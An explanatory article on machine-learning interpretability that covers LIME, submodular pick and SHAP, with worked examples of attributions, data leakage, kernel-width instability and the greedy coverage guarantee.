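# Explaining a model through representative predictions, and the unified framework for feature attribution: LIME, submodular pick and SHAP

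## Explaining one prediction and explaining a whole model

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's prediction by dividing it among the inputs that produced it. For example, they might attribute part of a bank's estimate of loan risk to the applicant's income and part to past debts. Two papers shaped much of the later work. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour near that one input. They also introduced submodular pick, which chooses a few explained predictions to represent the whole model. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that LIME and five other methods produce explanations of the same mathematical form. They argued that the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a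 joint payoff, is the right attribution within that form, and they named their framework SHAP.

### The basic terms

A black-box model is a model that people use only through its inputs and outputs. The term describes the user's access, not the model's complexity, so even a two-line formula is a black box to someone who never looks at it. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted an explainer that treats every model as a black box, partly so that it would work on future classifiers and partly so that practitioners could compare very different kinds of models.

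A feature is one part of an input that can receive credit, such as a word in a text, a patch of an image or a column in a table. An attribution is a number assigned to one feature for one prediction. It is positive if the feature raised the prediction and negative if the feature lowered it. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this evidence with medical knowledge about flu, which would not be possible if the model gave only the diagnosis.

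Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. To explain a large neural network or an ensemble of a thousand decision trees, people need a surrogate model, which is a simple model trained to imitate the complex one, or black box. *ReasonX* (2026), a paper on a tool for querying decision trees, describes how to build one. The analyst runs the black box on a set of inputs, replaces the true labels with the black box's predictions and trains a small decision tree on the result. If the inputs are the whole training set, the tree is a global surrogate. For a local surrogate, the analyst generates artificial inputs around the case to be explained, and the resulting explanation is valid only for that case.

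Swapping the labels matters because it makes the black box, and not the world, the surrogate's target. If the black box calls a benign tumour malignant, a good surrogate does the same. Fidelity is the measure of success here: how closely an explanation reproduces the outputs of the model it explains. *ExplainReduce* (2025), a method for condensing many local explanations into a few, computes it as an average loss,

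$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(g_i(x_i),\, f(x_i)\big),$$

where $f$ is the black box, $g_i$ is the surrogate responsible for input $x_i$, and $\ell$ is a penalty for disagreement, for instance the squared difference. If the black box outputs 0.80 and the surrogate 0.70, that input contributes 0.01. Under this formula a lower number means a better surrogate, which is confusing, and other authors turn the scale round.

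A more faithful surrogate is usually less simple, so *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) treats the choice of a surrogate as a trade-off between simplicity and faithfulness on the inputs the user cares about. A weight $\lambda$ sets how much of one the user will give up for the other. A fidelity score averaged over a neighbourhood can also overstate how well the surrogate fits at the input being explained. This happened in an experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), where most of the sampled inputs lay some way from that input and the surrogate agreed with its target better there than close by.

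A local explanation covers a single prediction, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves over all or most inputs. Neither can replace the other. Suppose a loan model uses age only for applicants under 21. Age then does not affect the prediction for a fifty-year-old but may decide the prediction for a twenty-year-old, and a global summary would rank it as a minor feature. Ribeiro and colleagues note that an explanation faithful everywhere would also be faithful near each input, but that nobody knows how to make such an explanation readable for complex models. A global surrogate simple enough to read tends to miss special cases like the applicants under 21. To give a global view, Ribeiro and colleagues kept the local explanations as they were and showed a person several of them.

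### Two questions about trust

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted both kinds of explanation because "trust" can refer to two practical decisions: whether to act on a prediction, and whether to rely on a model to behave reasonably after deployment. A doctor treating one patient faces the first decision, and a hospital considering buying the software faces the second.

The usual evidence for both is held-out accuracy. Developers set aside part of their labelled data, train the model on the rest, and count how often it gets the unseen part right. A classifier with 94% held-out accuracy errs on about six inputs in a hundred, but the doctor can't tell from this figure whether a particular patient is one of the six.

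Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether a prediction is more likely to be correct when its explanation shows that the model looked in a sensible place. They trained two neural networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and ran them on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were false alarms, so there were many errors to detect. For each flag, they measured how far the attribution concentrated on the chest. They then computed the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly drawn correct flag outscores a randomly drawn wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For one of the networks, attributions from LIME scored 0.496 at the home hospital, 0.411 at Stanford and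 0.600 in Hanoi. The networks' own confidence, measured as the distance from the decision threshold, scored between 0.61 and 0.69 at every site. This is probably because a confident false alarm also rests on strong evidence in the chest, as a true finding does. These results count against treating a plausible-looking map as a guarantee that the prediction is correct. However, the test covered only the location of the attributions, and no radiologist took part as a reader. It also did not examine whether a doctor learns something from a list of named symptoms.

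Held-out accuracy seems better suited to the hospital's decision, which concerns average performance. But it can still mislead in two ways. The first is leakage, which Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues define in *Leakage in data mining* as the introduction of information about the target that a modeller should not legitimately have. Ribeiro and colleagues use an example from the same group, in which a patient's identification number predicted the patient's disease.

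Patient identification numbers predicted cancer in a real dataset, from the KDD Cup 2008, a contest in detecting breast cancer from images. Perlich, Melville and colleagues, who won the contest, describe the pattern in *Breast Cancer Identification* (2008). The training data covered 1,712 patients, of whom 118 had cancer. Among the 254 patients with identification numbers below 20,000, 36% had a malignancy. The share was 1% among the 414 with numbers between 100,000 and 500,000, and 1.7% among the 1,044 with numbers above 4,000,000. The organisers later explained that they had combined examples from different time periods to get more positive cases. The pattern also held in the contest's test data, so any model that used it would score better on held-out data, although the identification numbers would not help predict cancer at another clinic.

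Ribeiro and colleagues argue that explanations would expose such a leak at once, because "patient ID" would appear in the list of reasons. That is right when the ID is itself a feature, but the image features also contained information about it. Using only benign spots, Perlich and colleagues predicted the range a patient's ID fell in from the 117 image features alone, with an AUC of 0.865 for the lowest range and 0.75 for the highest. Deleting the ID would therefore have left part of the leak in place. The organisers had not said what any of the 117 features meant, so a reader would have found no suspicious name in a list of attributions over them.

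Leaks of this kind still occur. *Label leakage through file headers* (Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi, 2026) examined six public collections of mammograms. One part of a Chinese collection had passed the paper's checks on image size and texture, but the serial number in the patient identifier still predicted malignancy there with an AUC of 0.9926 on test data. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's running list of published failures, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Princeton University), covered 648 affected papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

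How much a leak inflates a score depends heavily on the mechanism. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, ran 600 paired comparisons of clean and leaky procedures. Using test labels to encode categories added 2.42 points of AUC on average (on a scale of 100), and copying test cases into the training data added 1.52, while rescaling all the data before the split changed almost nothing. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found a similar spread over 2,047 datasets, from at most half a point for rescaling and similar steps to about 4 points for choosing among models by their test results. But Sharma left out features that stand in for the answer, as the patient number did, and leakage through those can account for nearly the whole score.

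Held-out accuracy also fails when the data a model meets in use differ from its training data, which researchers call dataset shift. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 newsgroups, a standard collection of messages from online discussion groups. It reached 94% held-out accuracy, but the explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from message headers that are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%, close to chance. A second version, trained after the researchers removed many such words by hand, scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by held-out accuracy would have meant picking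 the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

Testing on the held-out posts did not reveal the problem because they had the same headers as the training posts. Delzer and Bender (2026) write in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that validation and test data often contain the same accidental correlations as the training data, and performance stays high until the model is used in a new environment.

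It is hard to predict how far a network's performance will drop on X-rays from other hospitals. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a network on one large X-ray collection and measured an AUC of 0.921 on held-out images from that collection, 0.723 on a Spanish collection and 0.516 on one from Stanford. Chapagai and colleagues started from the same training collection and also tested on Stanford images, but the AUC of their comparable network fell only from 0.857 to 0.824, and in Hanoi it rose. They used labels agreed on by panels of radiologists, whereas Rafferty and Rajan used labels that software had extracted from written reports, so the labels may account for part of the larger drop. Even though the AUC of Chapagai and colleagues' network fell only slightly at Stanford, its detection rate for edema (fluid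 in the lungs) fell from 42.4% to 0.8% there when it kept the decision threshold from its home hospital.

In the newsgroup case, a reader caught the problem because they knew that "Posting" has nothing to do with God. That kind of check requires explanations that show the reader the right features and give trustworthy numbers.

### A score to divide between two symptoms

Judging whether to trust feature attributions is harder than it looks, even for a fully transparent model. In an experiment with human participants, Lundberg and Lee used a tiny model that computes a sickness score from two symptoms.

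| Fever | Cough | Sickness score |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| yes | no | 5 |
| no | yes | 5 |
| yes | yes | 2 |

The rule is medically odd, but it is a useful example because the effect of each symptom depends on the other. The table is the entire model, and the example involves no training data, data leakage or dataset shift.

A patient with both a fever and a cough scores 2. How much of that score is due to each symptom?

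One could start from a healthy person and add the symptoms one at a time. Fever takes the score from 0 to 5, so it gets +5, and cough then takes it from 5 to 2, so it gets −3. The two numbers add up to the patient's score of 2, as they should. But if cough is added first, it gets +5 and fever gets −3, even though the patient and the model are the same.

One could instead credit each symptom with its effect alone. Each symptom would then get +5, for a total of 10, although the score is only 2. One could also credit each symptom based on how the score changes when it is removed. Removing the fever would raise the score from 2 to 5, so the fever gets −3. The cough also gets −3, for a total of −6.

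An even split of 1 and 1 adds up to the right total and gives both symptoms the same number, which seems fair because they are interchangeable in the table. But the fever then gets a positive number even though this patient's score would rise without it. A doctor who took the +1 to mean that treating the fever would lower the score would be wrong.

No choice of points can match the whole table. An explanation that starts at 0 and adds a fixed number of points per symptom needs 5 for fever and 5 for cough to get the first three rows right, but then it wrongly gives 10 in the last row. Any sum of this kind must be wrong in at least one row, and someone has to decide where. We can't settle how to divide the 2 without an argument for preferring one set of requirements over the others.

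Submodular pick takes attributions already computed for many inputs and selects a few predictions whose explanations together show the features that matter most to the model. SHAP computes the attributions themselves, by averaging a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features can be added. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's explanations are sums of the same form as SHAP's, so submodular pick, though designed for LIME, can in principle use SHAP's attributions as well. Any errors in the attributions will also affect which predictions it selects. If an attribution method gave the fever all 2 points and the cough none, submodular pick would treat this patient as an example of the effect of fever, and would select a different case to show the effect of cough.

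## How LIME explains a single prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of an input, runs the black-box model on each copy and fits a small linear model to the outputs, whose coefficients are the attributions. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) surveyed LIME's variants in *Which LIME should I trust?* and counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited the original LIME paper by January 2025.

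### The algorithm

LIME first rewrites the input in a form that a person can read, which Ribeiro and colleagues call the interpretable representation. It gives each word in a text, or each patch of similar neighbouring pixels in an image, a value of 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. A review with 40 distinct words therefore becomes a row of 40 ones. The classifier's own input can be harder to read, since a text classifier may store a word as a long list of numbers and an image classifier stores a pixel as three colour values.

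Tabular data needs a different rule because a patient can't lack an age. In the usual rule, which Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe in *Explaining the Explainer*, the software divides each column's range into boxes, four by default, that hold equal shares of the training data. The switch is 1 when a value lies in the same box as the original value.

LIME then makes perturbed copies by turning switches off at random. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes the procedure for text: LIME draws a number between one and the number of distinct words, picks that many words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. By default it makes 5,000 copies. In an image, LIME greys out the chosen patches. The black box scores each copy, for instance with the probability that a review is positive, and the linear model is fitted to these scores.

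Copies that resemble the original count for more. LIME gives a copy $z$ of the input $x$ the weight

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is a distance between the two and $\sigma$, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls with distance. For text, the weight depends only on the share of words missing. At the default width, a copy that keeps half the words has a weight of 0.50 and a copy that keeps a quarter of them has 0.14, against 1 for the complete text.

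The explanation is the solution of

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_{g \in G}\,\big[\,L(g) + \Omega(g)\,\big], \qquad L(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_x(z_i)\,\big(f(z_i)-g(z_i')\big)^2 .$$

$f$ is the black box, and $G$ is the set of simple models that LIME may choose from, in practice linear ones. For copy $i$, the black box receives the altered text or image $z_i$, while the candidate $g$ receives only that copy's switches $z_i'$. The loss $L(g)$ is the sum of the squared differences between their outputs over all $N$ copies, each multiplied by the copy's weight. $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. The arg min is the $g$ with the smallest sum of loss and penalty, and this $\hat{g}$ is the explanation of $x$.

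In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, $\Omega$ is zero for a linear model with at most $K$ features and infinite for any model with more, so it acts as a hard limit. Finding the best $K$ features exactly is too slow, so LIME approximates the choice with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero by penalising their absolute size. Loosening the penalty lets more features into the model, and LIME selects $K$ of them this way. It then refits those $K$ by least squares without the penalty, because Lasso also shrinks the coefficients it keeps.

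The running time depends on the speed of the black box and the number of copies, not on the size of the dataset. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by Inception, Google's image network, took about ten minutes.

### The sickness score under different weights

The sickness score (0 with neither symptom, 5 with one and 2 with both) is small enough to fit by hand for the patient who has both. Four patterns of switches cover every possible copy, and with only two symptoms there is no need for Lasso. The two symptoms are interchangeable, so they get the same coefficient $w$, and the surrogate is

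$$g = c + w s,$$

where $s$ is the number of symptoms present and $c$ is the intercept, the surrogate's output when both are absent.

Suppose all four patterns have equal weight. Adding a symptom raises the score by 5 if the other symptom is absent and lowers it by 3 if the other is present. The fit averages the two effects, so $w = (5-3)/2 = +1$, with an intercept of 2.

Now suppose that the patient's own pattern has a weight of 1, each single symptom 0.5 and the healthy pattern 0.1. Writing $y$ for the score and $\pi$ for the weight, weighted least squares gives

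$$w = \frac{\sum \pi s y - \frac{(\sum \pi s)(\sum \pi y)}{\sum \pi}}{\sum \pi s^2 - \frac{(\sum \pi s)^2}{\sum \pi}} = \frac{9 - \frac{3 \times 7}{2.1}}{5 - \frac{3^2}{2.1}} = \frac{-1}{0.714} = -1.4 .$$

| Symptoms | Score | Surrogate with equal weights | Surrogate with weights 1, 0.5 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 2 | 4 | 2.53 |
| one | 5 | 3 | 3.93 |
| neither | 0 | 2 | 5.33 |

A doctor would read +1 as the fever raising this patient's score and −1.4 as the fever lowering it. Only the weights differ between the two explanations. The uneven weights give a better fit for the patient (2.53 against a true score of 2) but a very poor one for a healthy person.

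With LIME's own exponential kernel, one can follow the change of sign exactly. If $D^2$ is the number of missing symptoms, the weights are 1, $a$ and $a^2$, where $a = \exp(-1/\sigma^2)$, and the coefficient works out to

$$w = \frac{5a-3}{1+a}.$$

With a very wide kernel, $a$ is close to 1 and each symptom's coefficient is about +1. With a very narrow one, $a$ is close to 0 and the coefficient is about −3, which is the effect of either symptom on someone who already has the other. At $a = 0.6$, a width of about 1.4, the coefficient is exactly zero. LIME's explanation would then show no effect for either symptom, although removing either one would raise the score from 2 to 5.

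The result also depends on whether the linear model has an intercept. Ribeiro and colleagues write the model without one, while the text software that Mardaoui and Garreau analysed fits one. Without an intercept, the surrogate has to return 0 for a healthy person. Each symptom's coefficient is then +2.33 with equal weights and +1.8 with the uneven ones, so its sign no longer changes between the two weightings.

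### Tests on real classifiers

The newsgroup classifier, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, had 94% held-out accuracy but relied on header words such as "Posting". This type of model has no readable list of word weights, but LIME's explanation of a single post was enough to reveal the problem. Removing the headers didn't fix it, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters.

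Ribeiro and colleagues also explained Inception's prediction for a photograph showing an acoustic guitar. The model gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32 and "acoustic guitar" 0.24. The patches LIME picked out for the wrong answer included the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that such an explanation can raise trust in a model even when its prediction is wrong, by showing that the mistake is reasonable.

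Both examples rely on a person finding the explanation plausible. To test whether LIME finds the features a model uses, Ribeiro and colleagues trained models they could inspect, sparse logistic regressions and decision trees, on reviews of books and DVDs. Each model used at most ten words for any one review. They then used LIME to pick ten words per review and counted how many of the model's own words were among them. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of those words for both kinds of model on both sets of reviews. A greedy method, which removes the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changes, did much worse on the decision trees, because deleting a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged.

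This is good evidence that LIME's lists contain the right words when a model uses few of them. But extra words do not lower recall, and neither do coefficients with the wrong sign or size. On the sickness score, coefficients of +1 and −1.4 would both give perfect recall. The test also used 15,000 copies per explanation, three times the default for text.

LIME can include features that the model does not use for the case being explained. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) built a model that uses one pair of features when a switching feature is negative and a different pair when it is positive. For cases on the negative side, LIME still gave a non-zero coefficient to a feature from the unused pair, probably because some of the perturbed copies land on the positive side, where that pair does affect the output.

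Ribeiro and colleagues identified two limits of LIME. First, a list of present and absent image patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the model is reacting to the colour of the whole image. Second, if the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model will be faithful there. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the black box on the perturbed copies and showing the result to the user with the explanation.

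### Random variation between runs

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same input can disagree. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the method to be fairly robust to this noise because distant copies get low weights. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) traced the instability to those low weights. They explained one image twice, using different random seeds and 16,384 copies each time. The two explanations had a Jaccard index below 0.4, where 1 means identical selections and 0 means no overlap.

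For an image with 20 patches, a typical copy has ten patches off. With a kernel width of 0.25, given as LIME's default for images, that copy's weight is about $10^{-70}$ under the kernel as written. A copy with one patch off has a weight of about $10^{-7}$. Only one copy in 50,000 has at most one patch off, so a run of 16,384 copies will probably contain none. With so little weight on the data, the penalty on large coefficients dominates the fit and pulls all the coefficients towards zero.

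Their remedy is to draw copies in proportion to their weight, instead of drawing them evenly and weighting them afterwards. Both procedures converge to the same explanation, but the new one needs far fewer copies. A badly chosen width is still a problem. By their formula, each patch stays on with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$. At a width of 0.25, the chance of switching a given patch off is about one in ten million, so nearly every copy would be the untouched image. The runs would then agree with one another without showing which patches matter.

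This is also a reason for caution about scores for stability. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on images of documents, computes the score as

$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{a<b} \rho_s\big(\xi^{(a)}, \xi^{(b)}\big),$$

where $R$ is the number of runs, $\xi^{(a)}$ is the list of patch scores from run $a$, and $\rho_s$ is Spearman's rank correlation. A value of 1 means that every run ranks the patches in the same order. The order could still be wrong every time.

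Mardaoui and Garreau proved that for text the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows, so in principle more copies always help. Their bound on how many copies are enough contains the factor $e^{10/\nu^2}$, where $\nu$ is the kernel width in their notation. At the default width of 0.25, that factor is about $10^{69}$. The bound covers the worst case and doesn't estimate how many copies a typical review needs, but it is too large to offer any practical assurance.

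### Kernel width

Using more copies cannot settle which width to use, and the choice affects other explanations besides that of the sickness score. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments on real text, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a width of 0.1 and in favour of it at widths above 0.2. Amoukou and Brunel trained a random forest on German credit data with 20 features. When they explained its predictions at two widths, one half the other, a fifth of the coefficients changed sign.

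Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what happens in the easiest possible case, where the black box is itself linear. For $f(x) = a_1x_1 + \dots + a_dx_d + b$, their formula for the coefficient of feature $j$ in a table amounts to

$$\beta_j = a_j\,\big(m_j^{\text{in}} - m_j^{\text{out}}\big).$$

Here $m_j^{\text{in}}$ is the weighted average of feature $j$ over the copies in the same box as the original value, and $m_j^{\text{out}}$ is its weighted average over the rest. In a linear model, $a_j$ is the partial derivative, the rate at which the output changes when only feature $j$ changes. LIME's coefficients are thus proportional to the partial derivatives, and a feature that the model doesn't use gets zero, as it should.

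The factor in brackets is a drawback because it varies from feature to feature and with the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, with eight further features that had no effect. At a width of 1, LIME gave $x_1$ a coefficient of about 11.4 and $x_2$ about −4.1, although the model is equally sensitive to both. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of $x_2$ was zero but that of $x_1$ was not. A wide kernel centres the weighted copies on the average of the data, and a narrow one centres them on the original value. The coefficient is zero if, at some width in between, the centre falls exactly in the middle of the box, because the averages inside and outside the box are then equal. Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that users should not rely much on the size of the coefficients. They also show that the surrogate's output at the original input generally differs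 from the model's, however many copies LIME draws.

The theoretical results are more favorable for other kinds of model. Mardaoui and Garreau showed that the limiting explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, so LIME's explanation of a random forest is the average of its explanations of the trees. For simple decision trees on text, LIME gives large coefficients to the words that decide the outcome. For smooth image models, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that a patch's coefficient resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients, which add up the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a reference image to the actual one.

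The kernel can be too narrow, even though the explanation should be local. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) tested different widths with a random forest on wine data. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero, because nearly all the weight was on the original input and a constant fits a single point perfectly. The ranking of the features also changed between the default width of 0.75 and a width of 100. The paper proposes smoothed LIME, which lets a feature be partly switched off instead of only on or off. An image patch, for example, can fade part of the way to black, so there are always copies close to the original, however narrow the neighbourhood. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the coefficients approach the model's partial derivatives.

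Smoothed LIME does not work for text, because a word cannot be partly present. It also fails for random forests in small neighbourhoods. A forest's output changes in steps, so it is constant around almost every input, and the explanation is again all zeros. These zeros are mathematically correct, but they are useless to someone who wants to know why the forest made its prediction.

### Unrealistic inputs

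Perturbed copies may not resemble the real data. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* gives two examples from tabular data. Varying a tumour's radius and perimeter independently produced combinations that a statistical check flagged as unusual 66% of the time, compared with 12% when the sampler preserved the correlation between them. In census data, adding random noise to capital gains and losses, which are often zero and can't be negative, gave impossible values in about 73% of copies, and preserving the correlations did not help.

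The same paper compared LIME's sampler with one that redraws real records similar to the case in question. The black box was a random forest that predicted income from six census features, and the comparison covered 250 people. A check for anomalies flagged 35.9% of LIME's copies, 4.2% of the redrawn records and 10.1% of real records held out for comparison. The most important feature differed between the two samplers' explanations for 90% of the people, but it differed between two draws with the real-record sampler for only 8%. On nearby real people, the surrogate fitted to LIME's copies had a squared error of 0.0172, compared with 0.0064 for the surrogate fitted to redrawn records.

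Unrealistic combinations probably explain only a small part of this difference. In the paper, shuffling the columns of the redrawn records, which breaks the links between features but keeps their values in the same range, changed the most important feature for 20% of the people and hardly changed the error. LIME's sampler also draws from the whole dataset instead of the neighbourhood, which may matter more.

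*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) explains that, for tables, LIME weights an altered copy of the input by how many features it keeps, not by how far the replaced values moved. A copy that changes an age from 30 to 31 gets the same weight as one that changes it to 80. In the paper's example, the output is $2x_2^2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise, so a small change in $x_1$ has no effect far from the boundary. LIME's attribution to $x_1$ was still the same size there as right next to the boundary.

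Fitting a line only to points near the input also introduces errors. When Ghalebikesabi and colleagues did this for cases just below the boundary, $x_2$ got a positive attribution even though it lowers the output there, because the fit included points from the other side. Redrawing real records avoids impossible values, but it requires access to enough similar records. It is also unsuitable for someone who wants to know how the model would treat a case unlike any in the data.

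### Other surrogates and other variants

Some researchers keep the sampling and replace the linear model. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) argues that a surrogate must be simple enough to read but flexible enough to follow the black box near the input, and notes that decision trees are a common choice. A small tree would reproduce all four rows of the sickness table exactly, but its rules, such as "if fever and cough, then 2", would not give the doctor a number for the fever's contribution.

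HF-LIME, the method in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), samples more tightly around the input and fits a surrogate made of straight segments joined at bends. It had significantly lower error than LIME for every dataset and classifier tested, but the explanation is again less simple because a feature's effect can change along its range.

Knab and colleagues sort nearly fifty LIME variants by the step each alters and the problem each addresses. They warn that the problems interact. Making an explanation more local, for example, can make it slower to compute. The variants below address instability. Tan and colleagues point out that some remedies for instability take more computing time and that others risk overfitting, where the surrogate fits the quirks of a few cases.

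| Variant | What it changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DLIME | Uses training cases near the input in place of random copies | Needs the training data and may overfit |
| S-LIME (unrelated to smoothed LIME) | Estimates how many copies a stable explanation needs | May query the black box many more times |
| ALIME | Uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses data, to help draw and weight the copies | Requires training a second network |
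| BayLIME | Can add prior expectations about the coefficients to the regression | Makes the result depend on who sets the expectations |
| OptiLIME | Searches for a kernel width that balances stability and fidelity | Can give up fidelity to gain stability |

It is hard to tell which of these variants works best. Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of those they covered, and many papers compare a new variant only with the original LIME. Papers that also compare it with other variants mostly choose S-LIME or BayLIME, whose code is available.

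## How submodular pick selects representative predictions

Someone deciding whether to rely on a model has time to read only a few explanations. In Ribeiro and colleagues' terms, the budget $B$ is the number of explanations a person is willing to read, and the pick step is the choice of which $B$ predictions to show. Submodular pick makes this choice by comparing the explanations, and it counts each feature only once, even if several of the chosen explanations show it.

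### The explanation matrix and the coverage score

The method first arranges the explanations of $n$ inputs in a table, the explanation matrix $W$, with one row for each input and one column for each feature that appears in any explanation. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the absolute value of the weight of feature $j$ in explanation $i$, or 0 if the feature isn't in that explanation. LIME keeps at most $K$ features per explanation, so for text most entries are 0.

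Each feature then gets an importance,

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ij}},$$

which grows with the number of explanations that contain the feature and with its weight in them. The square root slows this growth. A word with a weight of 1 in 100 explanations has an importance of 10, and a word with the same weight in a single explanation has an importance of 1.

The feature coverage of a selection $V$ is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one selected explanation:

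$$c(V) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{some } i \in V \text{ has } W_{ij} > 0\big]\, I_j .$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the selection shows feature $j$ and 0 otherwise, so each feature counts at most once. The pick problem is to find the selection of at most $B$ explanations with the largest coverage.

These formulas need only a set of weights for each input, which methods other than LIME can also supply. *GraphLIME* (2020), for example, applies submodular pick to its own explanations of graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked items. However, the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that submodular pick assumes the model assigns each input a single class, although LIME can explain the output of a translation model one word at a time.

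### A selection by hand

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the method with five documents and five words. In the version below, the words are labeled a to e and every weight is 1.

| Explanation | a | b | c | d | e | Coverage alone | Gain once row 2 is in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.41 | – |
| Row 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.41 | 0 |
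| Row 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Importance | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | | |

Word b appears in four explanations, so its importance is √4 = 2. Word c appears in two and gets √2, or about 1.41.

Submodular pick uses a greedy algorithm. It starts with an empty selection and repeatedly adds the explanation that raises coverage the most until the selection contains $B$ explanations. With a budget of 2, it first takes row 2, which has a coverage of 3.41. Row 3 has the same coverage and shows the same words, so either could be chosen. After that, rows 3 and 4 would add no coverage. Row 1 would add only the word a, for a gain of 1, while row 5 would add d and e, for a gain of 2. The algorithm therefore takes row 5 and finishes with a coverage of 5.41 out of a possible 6.41, missing only a. No other pair of rows has higher coverage.

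A third pick would be row 1, which completes the coverage. With a larger budget, the algorithm would keep adding explanations that don't increase coverage, because it stops only when it has used up the budget, though a user could sensibly stop earlier.

### What the greedy algorithm guarantees

The method takes its name from a property of the coverage score. A score is submodular if it has diminishing returns: adding an item to a small selection gains at least as much as adding it to a larger selection that contains the small one. In symbols, for any selection $A$ contained in a selection $A'$, and any explanation $i$ outside $A'$,

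$$c(A \cup \{i\}) - c(A) \;\ge\; c(A' \cup \{i\}) - c(A').$$

Feature coverage behaves this way because an explanation adds coverage only through features the reader has not yet seen, and fewer of those remain as the selection grows. Row 1 adds 3 to the coverage if it is picked first, but only 1 if row 2 has already been picked.

Diminishing returns put a floor under the result. *The greedy algorithm for monotone submodular maximization*, a blog post from 2015, sets out the standard proof. Let $C^*$ be the coverage of the best possible selection of $B$ explanations, and $C$ the coverage that the greedy selection has reached so far. Adding all $B$ of the best explanations to the current selection would bring its coverage to at least $C^*$, so together they would add at least $C^* - C$. Because of diminishing returns, each of them adds at least as much when it goes in first as when it follows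 some of the others. At least one of them must therefore add $(C^* - C)/B$ or more on its own. The greedy algorithm takes the largest gain available, so every step closes at least $1/B$ of the remaining gap. After $B$ steps,

$$c(V_{\text{greedy}}) \;\ge\; \left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{B}\right)^{B}\right] C^* \;\ge\; \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) C^* \approx 0.63\, C^* .$$

Ribeiro and colleagues quote 63%, the limit as the budget grows. The bracketed expression, which *ExplainReduce* gives for its own greedy algorithm, is higher for realistic budgets, at 75% for two explanations, 67% for five and 65% for ten.

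The algorithm can miss the best selection even in a small case. Suppose three explanations contain the features {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5}, again with every weight equal to 1. Features 1 and 6 each appear once and have an importance of 1, and the other four each appear twice and have an importance of 1.41. The third explanation has the highest coverage, 5.66, so the algorithm picks it first. Either of the others then adds only one new feature, for a final coverage of 6.66. The first two explanations together cover all six features and reach 7.66. The greedy result is 87% of the best one, above the guaranteed 75%.

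With a budget of two, a computer could check every possible pick, since 1,000 candidates form only 499,500 pairs, but they form about 8 trillion sets of five. The pick problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every large instance exactly in a reasonable time unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP.

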